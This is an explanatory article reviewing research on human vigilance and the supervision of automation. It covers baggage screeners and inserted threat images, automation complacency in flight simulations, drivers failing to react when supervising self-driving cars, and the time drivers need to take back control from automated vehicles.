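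Airports respond by making threats appear more often. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. This gives screeners the kind of feedback that kept Mackworth's volunteers efficient, and it lets employers measure each screener's hit rate. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose scores are too low.

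The same study analysed 1.2 million inserted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who caught more of them were also more likely to catch auditors who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. However, it took about 100 inserted threats to rank a screener with even minimal reliability. In earlier research, screeners thought that about a third of the images looked unrealistic, so some hits may come from spotting a badly edited picture.

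For that reason, a high score doesn't mean that a screener would catch the same share of real weapons. In the airport studies described below, screeners caught roughly 85% to 95% of inserted threats. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which airport staff missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. The gap is large enough to matter, even though the two figures come from different places and a smuggled weapon can also get past staff who aren't at the X-ray screen.

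Inserting images does not always improve detection. For a doctoral thesis on closed-circuit television (CCTV), *Optimal characteristics of inserted graphic objects in stimulating CCTV operator vigilance*, Donald (2011) added images to a surveillance video, some of them related to the behaviour viewers were looking for. The images seemed to make the viewers more alert but did not significantly increase the number of real incidents they detected.

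### Baggage screeners and the 20-minute limit

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, cabin baggage screeners should "normally" review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes not reviewing them. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Screeners usually spend the interval on another checkpoint task, such as searching bags by hand.

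Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes the 20-minute limit as a precaution that probably came from laboratory experiments on vigilance. It does not seem to be based on research on baggage screening. The evidence for this history is a conversation with an airport security expert, so it is uncertain.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested the limit in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* by persuading an international airport to relax it for four months. They randomly assigned screeners to two groups and analysed those who completed at least eight sessions. The 22 in one group could screen for up to 60 minutes and stop sooner if they felt tired, while the 19 in the other kept to about 20 minutes. All worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint and spent less than four seconds per image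 on average.

The group with long sessions caught 85.5% of inserted threats, and the group with short sessions caught 85.7%. Within the long sessions, the hit rate held steady at low and average workloads. It fell over time only when screeners viewed many images a minute, which applied to about 15% of the images. At every workload, screeners worked faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on.

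Screeners could choose when to stop, which makes these results look somewhat better than those from a compulsory hour would. Long sessions averaged 35 minutes, and the data for the final stretch come only from sessions that screeners had chosen to continue. The 15 screeners who answered a survey said, on average, that the work became difficult after 39 minutes and that about 32 minutes was ideal. The workload measure is also ambiguous. The researchers counted the images a screener processed per minute, and a high count could mean either a long queue of passengers or a screener in a hurry.

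Meuter and Lacherez had found the same combination in 2016, using records of inserted threats at another airport. Buser and colleagues report that the hit rate in that study stayed level for screeners handling few images, but for those handling more than 5.4 a minute, it dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The share of threats these screeners missed therefore roughly doubled, and most of the increase came after the point where the European rule would have stopped them. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes an airport study with a similar result, in which the hit rate under high workload began to decline after ten minutes and then fell faster.

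The rule fits the evidence fairly well for busy periods, and its exemption for interrupted flows covers some quieter ones. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports could extend sessions to 30 or 40 minutes. That seems reasonable for a remote screening room where bags arrive at a moderate rate and screeners are allowed to stop, but the 2016 figures are a reason not to do it at a crowded checkpoint.

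### Why the field and the laboratory differ

Some researchers think the field evidence is no more reassuring than the laboratory evidence. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) cite a review that found performance declining within 5 to 15 minutes among military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding personnel. They infer from the size of the effects that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance. Partial η², the statistic they use, does not show this because it can leave out variation from other sources, such as differences between people. In the airport experiment, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as time, workload and the other measured factors combined. It is still unclear why performance declined early in the jobs the review covered but not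 in mammography.

Control over the pace is probably the most important difference. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, so a reader whose attention drifts can look again, whereas the double jump on Mackworth's clock was over in a second. This would explain why baggage screeners' performance declined only when images came quickly, and it fits several older studies that Ghylin, Drury and colleagues summarise in *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task* (2007). Aircraft inspectors who set their own pace and took rest breaks performed as well in the second half of a four-hour task as in the first. Inspectors checking chicken carcasses on a moving line improved at first, then slowly got worse for more than an hour and ended below their starting level. When people looked for weeds from a helicopter, which kept moving whether or not they were concentrating, their detection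 performance fell by almost half from morning to afternoon, far more than in any of the mammography studies.

Screeners who control their own pace can still miss more threats as a session goes on. Ghylin and colleagues analysed 66 working screeners who searched simulated bag images without breaks for four hours, or until they had seen 1,000. The screeners caught significantly fewer threats in the third and fourth hours than in the first. False alarms also fell, and their ability to tell bags with threats from bags without them did not change, so they had become more reluctant to report a threat. They also spent less time searching each image. Their detection rate may have fallen because they were not free to rest. The mammogram readers chose their own breaks, and the airport screeners who worked long sessions reported feeling more engaged than those on the usual rota. But in an hour of simulated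 screening, novices performed no differently with fixed breaks than with spontaneous ones.

Expertise helps in some jobs. In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015) asked 42 CCTV operators and 31 novices to spot four kinds of behaviour in a 90-minute surveillance video. Novices got worse over time, and so did operators who combined surveillance with other control-room work. Operators who specialised in surveillance held steady for an hour and then improved. People who stay in specialist surveillance jobs may have been unusually attentive to begin with, so experience may not fully explain the difference. Overall performance was still poor, as participants detected only half of the target behaviours even though all were visible on the screen.

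Whether vigilance declines depends less on the stakes than one might expect. The RAF's radar observers had strong reasons to find submarines, yet their performance declined. By contrast, Buser describes a laboratory test in which professional screeners searched images for an hour with no real danger to anyone. Those who worked straight through performed as well as those who took breaks, although they became more reluctant to report a threat and may have felt more distress.

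### Watching a machine that keeps running

A person who watches a continuously running machine usually has the expertise and stakes of a mammogram reader, but not the control over pace or the freedom to rest. A control-room operator cannot pause a chemical plant to study a doubtful reading, and can leave the desk only if someone else takes over. The operator may also have nothing to decide for hours, whereas a mammogram reader has to make a decision about every woman. Sharpe and colleagues call passive monitoring of automation "perhaps the worst possible fit for human attentional architecture". Lifeguards are a closer comparison than mammogram readers because they cannot pause what they are watching, and the research that Sharpe and colleagues cite found that lifeguards' performance declined after as little as five minutes.

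The comparison has exceptions, such as faults that stay on the display until someone deals with them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also mention a study that mixed simulated targets into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 radar operators, although a modest decline could easily go undetected in a group that small.

Supervisors who work through a queue of finished cases are in a much better position. Someone who checks insurance claims after a program has assessed them can, like a mammogram reader, spend longer on a difficult claim and take breaks between claims, provided the queue is short enough.

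## Experiments on watching automation that seldom fails

An airport screener expects most bags to be harmless because most bags are. Someone supervising an automated system has a further reason to relax, because the machine has handled nearly every problem correctly so far. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine less as it proves reliable. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of aircraft incidents, defines complacency partly as "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Psychologists have shown repeatedly that people miss the failures of reliable machines, but they disagree about whether those people were monitoring badly, and so about whether their assumption was unjustified.

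### Constant and varying reliability

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults a simplified flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. The volunteers kept a moving target centred with a joystick, balanced fuel between tanks by switching pumps on and off, and supervised a program that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge shifted away from its normal position. Usually the program detected the shift, lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the program failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press a key.

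For one group, the program's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of these volunteers, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For a second group, the program switched between those two levels from one block to the next. After the fourth block, the group with varying reliability caught more than 80% of the faults that the program missed, while detection in the group with constant reliability remained low. When the researchers turned the program off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the other.

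Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the program missed two or seven faults in each block. The researchers had expected consistency to matter because of the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising it if the device keeps behaving the same way. But they were surprised that the level of reliability did not also matter.

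The researchers told the volunteers to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but to respond to anything the program missed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the automation was. In these experiments, complacency depended on other tasks competing for attention.

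Even the better program missed one fault in eight, which made it far less reliable than any automation an airline would buy. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman moved closer to real conditions by testing people on a single failure per session. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, count this experiment among several in which people responded very poorly the first time apparently perfect automation failed. Single failures are realistic, but each volunteer provides only one hit or miss, so measuring the hit rate precisely requires many volunteers.

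The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time, either overlooking problems that an automated aid had missed or following its faulty prompts, even though the information they needed to catch these errors was available.

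### How often it makes sense to look

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency. To call someone complacent, they wrote, is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them continuously. The sensible policy is to check each one as often as it needs, and a reliable machine needs few checks. Some of its failures will then happen between checks, so a missed failure proves poor monitoring only if the person checked less often than they should have.

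Suppose the owner of a greenhouse does paperwork in the house while an automatic watering system runs. If a valve sticks open, it costs £1 a minute in water and ruined seedlings until the owner closes it. Each trip to check costs 30p in interrupted work. If the owner checks every T minutes, a fault runs for T/2 minutes on average before the owner finds it. If a valve sticks once every N hours on average, then

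cost per hour = (60/T) × £0.30 + (1/N) × (T/2) × £1.

The first part is the cost of checking and the second is the cost of faults. The total is lowest when T = 6 × √N. The owner should check every 6 minutes if the valve sticks once an hour, and once an hour if it sticks once in 100 hours.

If a neighbour counts any fault that runs for more than 6 minutes as a miss, the owner catches every fault of the bad valve but only one in ten faults of the good one. The neighbour could easily conclude that the good valve had made the owner careless, although the owner followed the cheapest possible schedule for both valves. The good valve is also much better to own, costing 60p an hour in total against £6 for the bad one. The ten-second limit in the flight simulation served the same purpose as the neighbour's 6-minute limit.

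The objection is correct about what a miss can prove, but it does not explain all of the 1992 results. By the greenhouse rule, a program that misses seven faults in ten minutes should be checked nearly twice as often as one that misses two. Volunteers with the worse program should therefore have caught a larger share of its failures. They did not, although the groups were small enough to hide a modest difference. Volunteers with varying reliability also caught far more failures than those with constant reliability, though both faced about as many overall. Moray and Inagaki could reply that people should look more often when reliability changes, because each look also shows how well the machine is currently working. That may explain the varying group's results, but not why volunteers with constant reliability did no better when the program failed more often.

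A better test is to work out the best pattern of monitoring for a particular task and compare people's monitoring with it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation with one automated task. In its model, unlike in the greenhouse, the best pattern doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which supports the idea that they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when growing trust should have made it worse. They may have been learning a difficult task instead.

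Researchers therefore need to record where people looked, as well as count what they missed, before they can call anyone complacent. Whether someone was complacent matters a great deal for blame but much less for safety, because the greenhouse owner who checks once an hour has done nothing wrong and will still sometimes find a flood.

### Watching the road from an automated car

Drivers of partly automated cars are supposed to watch the road all the time, so they cannot excuse a missed hazard by saying it was sensible to look elsewhere. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether people can keep watching for the length of an ordinary journey. Volunteers watched for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), they detected 30% fewer hazards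 at the end of the drive than at the start. Their reactions also slowed during the drive, and they described the task as demanding and stressful.

Researchers from Rice University and Texas Tech University ran a similar 40-minute test with 60 drivers. Electronics360, a trade publication, reports that the drivers' accuracy fell by 7% to 21%. Most failed to notice vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions and were intruding into their lane. The researchers made monitoring harder for some drivers, by presenting events more often or making the location of hazards less predictable, and those drivers detected fewer hazards.

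These declines look like the ordinary vigilance decrement. They also seem to conflict with the 1993 finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do. Differences between the tasks could explain this. A gauge has one normal position, so it is easy to recognise when the pointer has left it. A driver has to judge, before passing a junction, whether a car waiting there is in the wrong place.

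### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

Victor and colleagues tested 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, on a track in Sweden. Each supervised a car that drove itself almost flawlessly for half an hour, at up to 70 km/h, behind another car. The car in front then swerved around an obstacle, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable model of a car, and the driver had about three seconds to avoid it.

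In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise the car and no reminders. Eleven of them took their eyes off the road for more than 8 seconds at a time. The longest glance, at the centre of the steering wheel, lasted almost 40 seconds. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, so no driver could hit the obstacle.

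In the other two experiments, the car did not respond to the obstacle. Sixteen drivers had read a two-page manual about the car's limits. The other 60 had attended a half-hour class, where they learned that the car did not detect objects on the road and watched a video of a driver having to deal with one. The car reminded all the drivers to watch the road if they looked away too long, and reminded 30 of them to hold the wheel. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle.

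| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class | Eyes on road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on road | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Car | 5 of 15 |

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed videos of the 76 drivers and found that all but one kept their eyes on the road for the whole of the last two seconds. The obstacle had also been visible about 11 seconds ahead (14 in the original paper), before the leading car hid it again. Yet none of the drivers who crashed braked, and about half never steered.

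After the test, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. The high-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at about the same moment, typically between 7 and 8 seconds before reaching the obstacle, but the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before it and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. Trust therefore seems to have had little effect on how soon drivers noticed something was happening, and more on how soon they decided it was their job to respond.

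Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by what each driver expected to see. Someone driving by hand sees an object growing larger in the windscreen as a reason to brake or steer. A driver who believes the car will brake expects the object to grow for a while, and becomes alarmed only when the car should already have braked. By then, most of the time available to intervene has passed. One driver who crashed said, "I thought that the car would brake or stop".

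Some of the drivers may have looked at the obstacle without taking it in. Four of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had not noticed the bag until the leading car swerved, although they had been looking at the road ahead when the bag first came into view. Victor and colleagues think wrong expectations explain the crashes better than failures of perception do, but they accept that their experiments cannot rule out failures of perception. In either case, an eye-tracking camera would have registered these drivers as paying attention.

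The split between 21 crashes and none makes the trust ratings look like stronger evidence than they are. Drivers gave the ratings after the event, and someone who has just driven into an inflatable car without braking may say "I trusted it" because no other explanation comes to mind. The 28% crash rate is also a poor guide to what would happen on a road, because the drivers knew they were in a test with a safety driver on board. Two of those who hit the bag had decided not to intervene, and some participants said that hitting it would probably not have been dangerous.

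Victor and colleagues also had no group that drove by hand, so their results do not show how many people would have hit the obstacle in an ordinary car. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared manual driving with Level 2 driving. Drivers began their first evasive manoeuvre significantly later at Level 2 than when driving by hand, and they came closer to a collision. When driving by hand, most responded to a hazard before it had fully developed.

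### Supervising AI systems

Sharpe and colleagues expect the same problem with AI systems that read medical scans, sort patients by urgency or look for anomalies in industrial plants. Such systems change the operator's job from finding problems to checking what an algorithm has found. As the algorithm improves, they argue, operators will disengage further and will be least prepared on the rare occasions when it is wrong. Sharing the job among several people may not solve this, because each can reasonably assume that a colleague or the AI system will catch the error. The World Economic Forum's article extends Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to lawyers who review AI-drafted contracts.

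Both are predictions from research on older kinds of automation. Sharpe and colleagues say that researchers still need to study people who oversee diagnostic AI, and they know of very little evidence on teams. The predictions are plausible, but the older experiments may be a poor guide to how large the effect will be. The volunteers in the flight simulation could see at a glance that a pointer was out of place. A mistake in an AI system's summary of a patient's history may look exactly like a correct statement, and a reviewer would have to read the original records to find it. Because that takes far more time and effort than a glance, by the logic of the greenhouse a sensible reviewer would check less often and miss more errors without being complacent.

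### Training, reminders and varied reliability

Reminders made drivers look at the road more. From 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received reminders had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for drivers who didn't. In the second experiment, which introduced the reminders along with the manual, nobody looked away for longer than 8 seconds. It is unknown how many crashes the reminders prevented, because the car braked by itself in the only experiment without them.

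Making drivers hold the wheel had no visible benefit. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it hit the obstacle, compared with 7 of the 30 who had attended the same class but could take their hands off. Those who had to hold the wheel did not steer earlier either. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Holding the wheel may also matter more when a car drifts sideways than when there is an obstacle ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which more drivers corrected a drift out of the lane when those who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands on the wheel.

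Drivers who attended the class crashed only slightly less often than those who had just read the two-page manual (27% compared with 31%). Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of faultless driving can override what people learned in a classroom. Some drivers crashed even after experiencing a failure themselves. In the second experiment, all 16 drivers had felt the car drift into the next lane 15 minutes before they reached the bag. Six of them let it drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag.

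Varying the reliability of the automation had by far the largest effect in any of these experiments, but it is hard to apply in practice. The volunteers who did well had a program that missed almost half of all faults in alternate blocks, and no one would make a good autopilot worse to keep its pilot alert. An employer could get some of the same benefit by planting artificial failures, as airports do with images of weapons. This is easy to do safely with X-ray images but much harder with a car in traffic.

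A clear, timely signal may help more than any of this. When researchers tested an automated car that issued a takeover request before the same kind of obstacle, nobody crashed. Those drivers did not have to work out for themselves that they needed to take over, but a car can issue such a request only if it detects in time that it cannot handle the situation.

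## Simulator experiments on taking back control of a car

When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, the driver has to put down a phone or a book, work out what is happening on the road and start driving before the automation reaches its limit. Engineers need to know how long this takes because it determines how far ahead the car must detect a problem. At 120 km/h, a car that gives ten seconds' warning has to detect the problem from 333 metres away.

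The time the car allows is the time budget. The driver spends the first part of it, the takeover time, getting from the request to the first deliberate steering or braking. The rest is the takeover buffer, in which the driver must complete the manoeuvre:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

A driver who starts to brake 3 seconds into a 7-second time budget has 4 seconds left to stop or change lanes.

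### From the request to steady driving

In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator and told them that the car was flawless and would alert them if they had to take over. The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway while they worked on a visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon lit up on the instrument panel. At the same moment, the vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing an accident that blocked the lane. The driver could brake to a stop or move into the empty middle lane.

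Cameras and an eye tracker recorded when each driver looked away from the task, first looked at the road and touched the wheel. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) places the two eye movements in a first stage called orientation, because drivers make them before they have decided what to do. In the second stage, drivers put their hands on the wheel and begin to brake or steer. Gold and colleagues measured takeover time up to the first deliberate movement in this stage. They counted a movement as deliberate once the wheel had turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal had moved through 10% of its range, since drivers make smaller movements just to steady the car.

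Other researchers measure takeover time to different end points. Cao and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and list thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees of steering and from 0.036% to 10% of the brake pedal's range. In 30 of the papers, researchers measured the time until drivers switched off the automation, which in some cars requires only pressing a button.

Reported takeover times can differ several-fold depending on which action counts as taking over. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles*, tested 39 drivers aged 60 to 81 who were reading aloud from a tablet when the request to take over came. On average, they had their eyes on the road, hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 2.88 seconds. They first braked, accelerated or steered deliberately after 4.33 seconds, and signalled a lane change to avoid a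 stationary car after 15.68 seconds.

After drivers start steering again, they take time to return to normal driving. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway. In one session the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another it switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds. Drivers made few steering corrections for about the first 10 seconds after a switch-off, then made exaggerated ones. Their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds. Their gaze also wandered for up to 40 seconds if the automation had switched off because they were looking away.

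Those switch-offs happened on gentle curves with no obstacle to avoid, so some drivers may have steered little at first because they did not need to. But that would not explain the burst of corrections that followed. A driver who avoids one obstacle within a few seconds may therefore still be steering unevenly if a second appears half a minute later.

### Averages from 129 experiments

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest analysis of takeover times, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. The experiments gave 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each condition. These means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

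The 2.72 seconds is an average of group averages, and the range also covers group averages, so the slowest individuals took longer than 19.79 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the same results, that individual times could have been much longer than the means. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, calls the 520 means "takeover cases", which makes them sound like individual drivers. The averages also omit drivers who never responded, because they have no takeover time.

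Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time gives some information about the slowest drivers. Across 397 of the conditions, the mean and the standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82. When drivers take longer on average, their times therefore also tend to vary more, with some drivers taking much longer than the mean.

To estimate what each factor does, the researchers compared conditions within the same experiment, where little else differed.

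| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Larger time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
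| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer experiments.

Holding a phone slows takeover mainly because drivers have to move their arms back to the controls. Zhang and colleagues cite another of their experiments, in which moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than perceiving the request and thinking about it. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, found, consistent with this, that tasks occupying the eyes and mind lengthened takeover times, and did so more when they also occupied the hands.

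The size of the effect is less certain. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 means, holding a device added 0.56 seconds to the predicted takeover time in a typical urgent situation, raising it from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds. That increase is less than half the figure in the table. The model adjusts for urgency and other conditions, but it relies partly on comparisons between experiments that differed in ways nobody recorded.

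Researchers disagree about whether tasks that occupy only the mind slow takeovers. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of listening, talking or memory tasks after controlling for other factors. *Steering through Time* (2026), a simulator study, reports the slowest takeovers when drivers were having a conversation and a pedestrian appeared unexpectedly. An experiment by Körber and colleagues, summarised in a review by Liang and colleagues, suggests that conversation usually matters less than traffic. Young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds in light or heavy traffic and about 0.4 in medium traffic.

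Practice makes the overall average takeover time misleadingly short. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through more than one condition, and drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Someone who buys a reliable automated car may go months between takeover requests and forget much of what they learned from the last one. The first takeover in an experiment is therefore a better guide to how quickly that driver would respond than the average of several.

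### Fast reactions and bad manoeuvres

Gold and colleagues gave half their drivers a time budget of 5 seconds and the other half 7 seconds. They excluded four people who had already been paying attention to the road, leaving 28. With the shorter budget, drivers who braked did so after 2.06 seconds on average, and those who steered did so after 2.27. With the longer budget, the times were 3.10 and 3.65 seconds.

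Liang and colleagues report in their review that drivers with 5 seconds to take over first acted after a mean of 2.10 seconds, and drivers with 7 seconds after a mean of 2.89. That left 2.9 and 4.1 seconds. Drivers with the two extra seconds therefore used about 0.8 of them before acting and had 1.2 more for the manoeuvre.

The faster group did not drive better. Three of its members stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder unnecessarily. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues point out that both groups could have had accidents if a vehicle had been in the blind spot.

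The researchers also had 13 people drive the same route by hand. They measured how hard each driver braked and swerved by the car's peak acceleration, which indicates how close the tyres came to losing their grip. In the 5-second condition, the peak averaged 6.8 m/s² for drivers taking over from automation and 2.9 for manual drivers. In the 7-second condition, it averaged 5.7 and 1.8. On average, drivers taking over with 7 seconds still braked and swerved harder than manual drivers with 5.

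The experiment gives good evidence that automation made the manoeuvre harder, but weaker evidence that 7 seconds is better than 5, because the difference in acceleration between those two groups was not statistically significant. It did not show that 7 seconds is enough, but *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that many later researchers adopted 7 seconds as their standard time budget.

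Takeover quality is how well drivers handle the car after they begin to act. Cao and colleagues found that researchers most often measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane, or how close it came to a collision, in seconds left before impact at the current speed. No single measure is sufficient, because a driver can keep well clear of an obstacle by braking so hard that the car behind has no time to stop.

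Li and colleagues' experiment shows that takeover time can be a poor measure of danger. The researchers tested 76 drivers, young and old, in clear weather, rain, snow and fog, and gave them 20 seconds each time to avoid a stationary car. The older drivers' takeover time was almost the same in fog (4.36 seconds) as in clear weather (4.46 seconds). But the 76 drivers together had 50 collisions and near misses in fog, 23 in snow, and two in clear weather and rain combined.

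Poor visibility probably explains most of this. Drivers could see about 100 metres in the simulated fog. On the motorway, a driver who kept to the car's speed of 60 mph would have seen the obstacle less than 4 seconds before reaching it, so it was out of sight for about 16 seconds of the 20-second budget. A request that also described the hazard would have given drivers something to act on sooner.

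### What drivers can do and what they choose to do

Drivers consistently take longer to act when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review in which Eriksson and Stanton found mean takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds of warning, 2.05 with 4 seconds, 2.69 with 6 seconds and 3.04 with 7 seconds. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites evidence that drivers take 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer for each extra second of warning.

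Drivers given a longer warning take longer to take over, even though the extra warning doesn't reduce how fast they are able to respond. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from Summala's review of braking times in ordinary driving, between a driver's ability to act quickly and the motivation to do so. Drivers with plenty of time have no reason to grab the wheel at once. They can check the mirrors, move the seat back into position and look at the road before they take over.

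Drivers usually take longer to resume control when nothing is urgent. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that Eriksson and Stanton measured non-urgent takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in 2017, with a long tail of slow responses. They argued that researchers should publish the whole distribution because no single figure describes it. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which drivers without time pressure typically took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure, depending on what they had been doing.

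The shortest and longest average takeover times in Zhang and colleagues' paper fit the same explanation. One group only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds. Another group, in an experiment by Politis and colleagues, saw a 60-second countdown and took over after 19.8 seconds. This doesn't show that they needed that long, because they still had about 40 seconds left.

Part of the pattern may come from how researchers calculate averages. In a 5-second test, a driver who would have needed 6 seconds hits the obstacle and may drop out of the average, which makes the remaining drivers look faster. But this cannot explain much of Gold and colleagues' result. Braking times in their 5-second group clustered around 2.06 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.34 seconds, so few of those drivers can have been close to running out of time.

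Drivers' motivation may also hide differences in their ability. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time, although older people react more slowly in simple tests. They suggest that cautious older drivers take over promptly even when they could wait. Li and colleagues found that older drivers took over more slowly, but the gap shrank from 1.4 seconds in clear weather to 0.1 seconds in fog because younger drivers took over more slowly in fog.

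A mean takeover time from a relaxed experiment overstates how long drivers need to make a first movement. A mean from an urgent experiment is closer to the shortest time they can manage, but only for that first movement. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, all the drivers could begin to act within 5 seconds, but some swerved onto the hard shoulder when they did. Whether drivers can take over in a given time therefore depends on how well they must do it.

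Drivers who get more warning use only part of the extra time before they act. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, included in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers had time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, and their mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. With 15 seconds of warning instead of 3, drivers first acted about one second later and had about eleven more seconds for the manoeuvre.

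### How many drivers a time budget leaves out

The slowest drivers are the most likely to crash, and we can learn little about them from an average alone. Li and colleagues' older drivers, who were reading when the request came, had a mean takeover time of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If we assume a shape for the distribution, we can use these figures to estimate how many drivers would be too slow to take over in a given time.

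Takeover times cluster at the short end and trail off towards long ones. A log-normal distribution has this shape, which means that the logarithms of the times form an ordinary bell curve. The spread σ and centre μ of that curve follow from the mean and standard deviation:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²) = 0.166, so σ = 0.407

μ = ln(4.33) − 0.166 / 2 = 1.383

The logarithm of 7 is 1.946, which is (1.946 − 1.383) / 0.407 = 1.38 standard deviations above the centre. About 8% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about 8% of these drivers would not yet have acted after 7 seconds. The same calculation for 10 seconds gives 1.2%.

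The driver must start early enough to finish avoiding the obstacle before the time budget runs out. If the manoeuvre takes 4 seconds, drivers with a 10-second budget must begin within 6 seconds, and about 16% of them would not.

| Time budget | Drivers who have not acted when it ends | Drivers without a 4-second buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 8% | 76% |
| 10 s | 1.2% | 16% |
| 14 s | 0.1% | 1.2% |

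A budget of 10 seconds is more than twice the mean takeover time in this example, but it is too short for about one driver in six. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers the same 10 seconds in its Level 3 cars, according to Liang and colleagues' 2025 paper.

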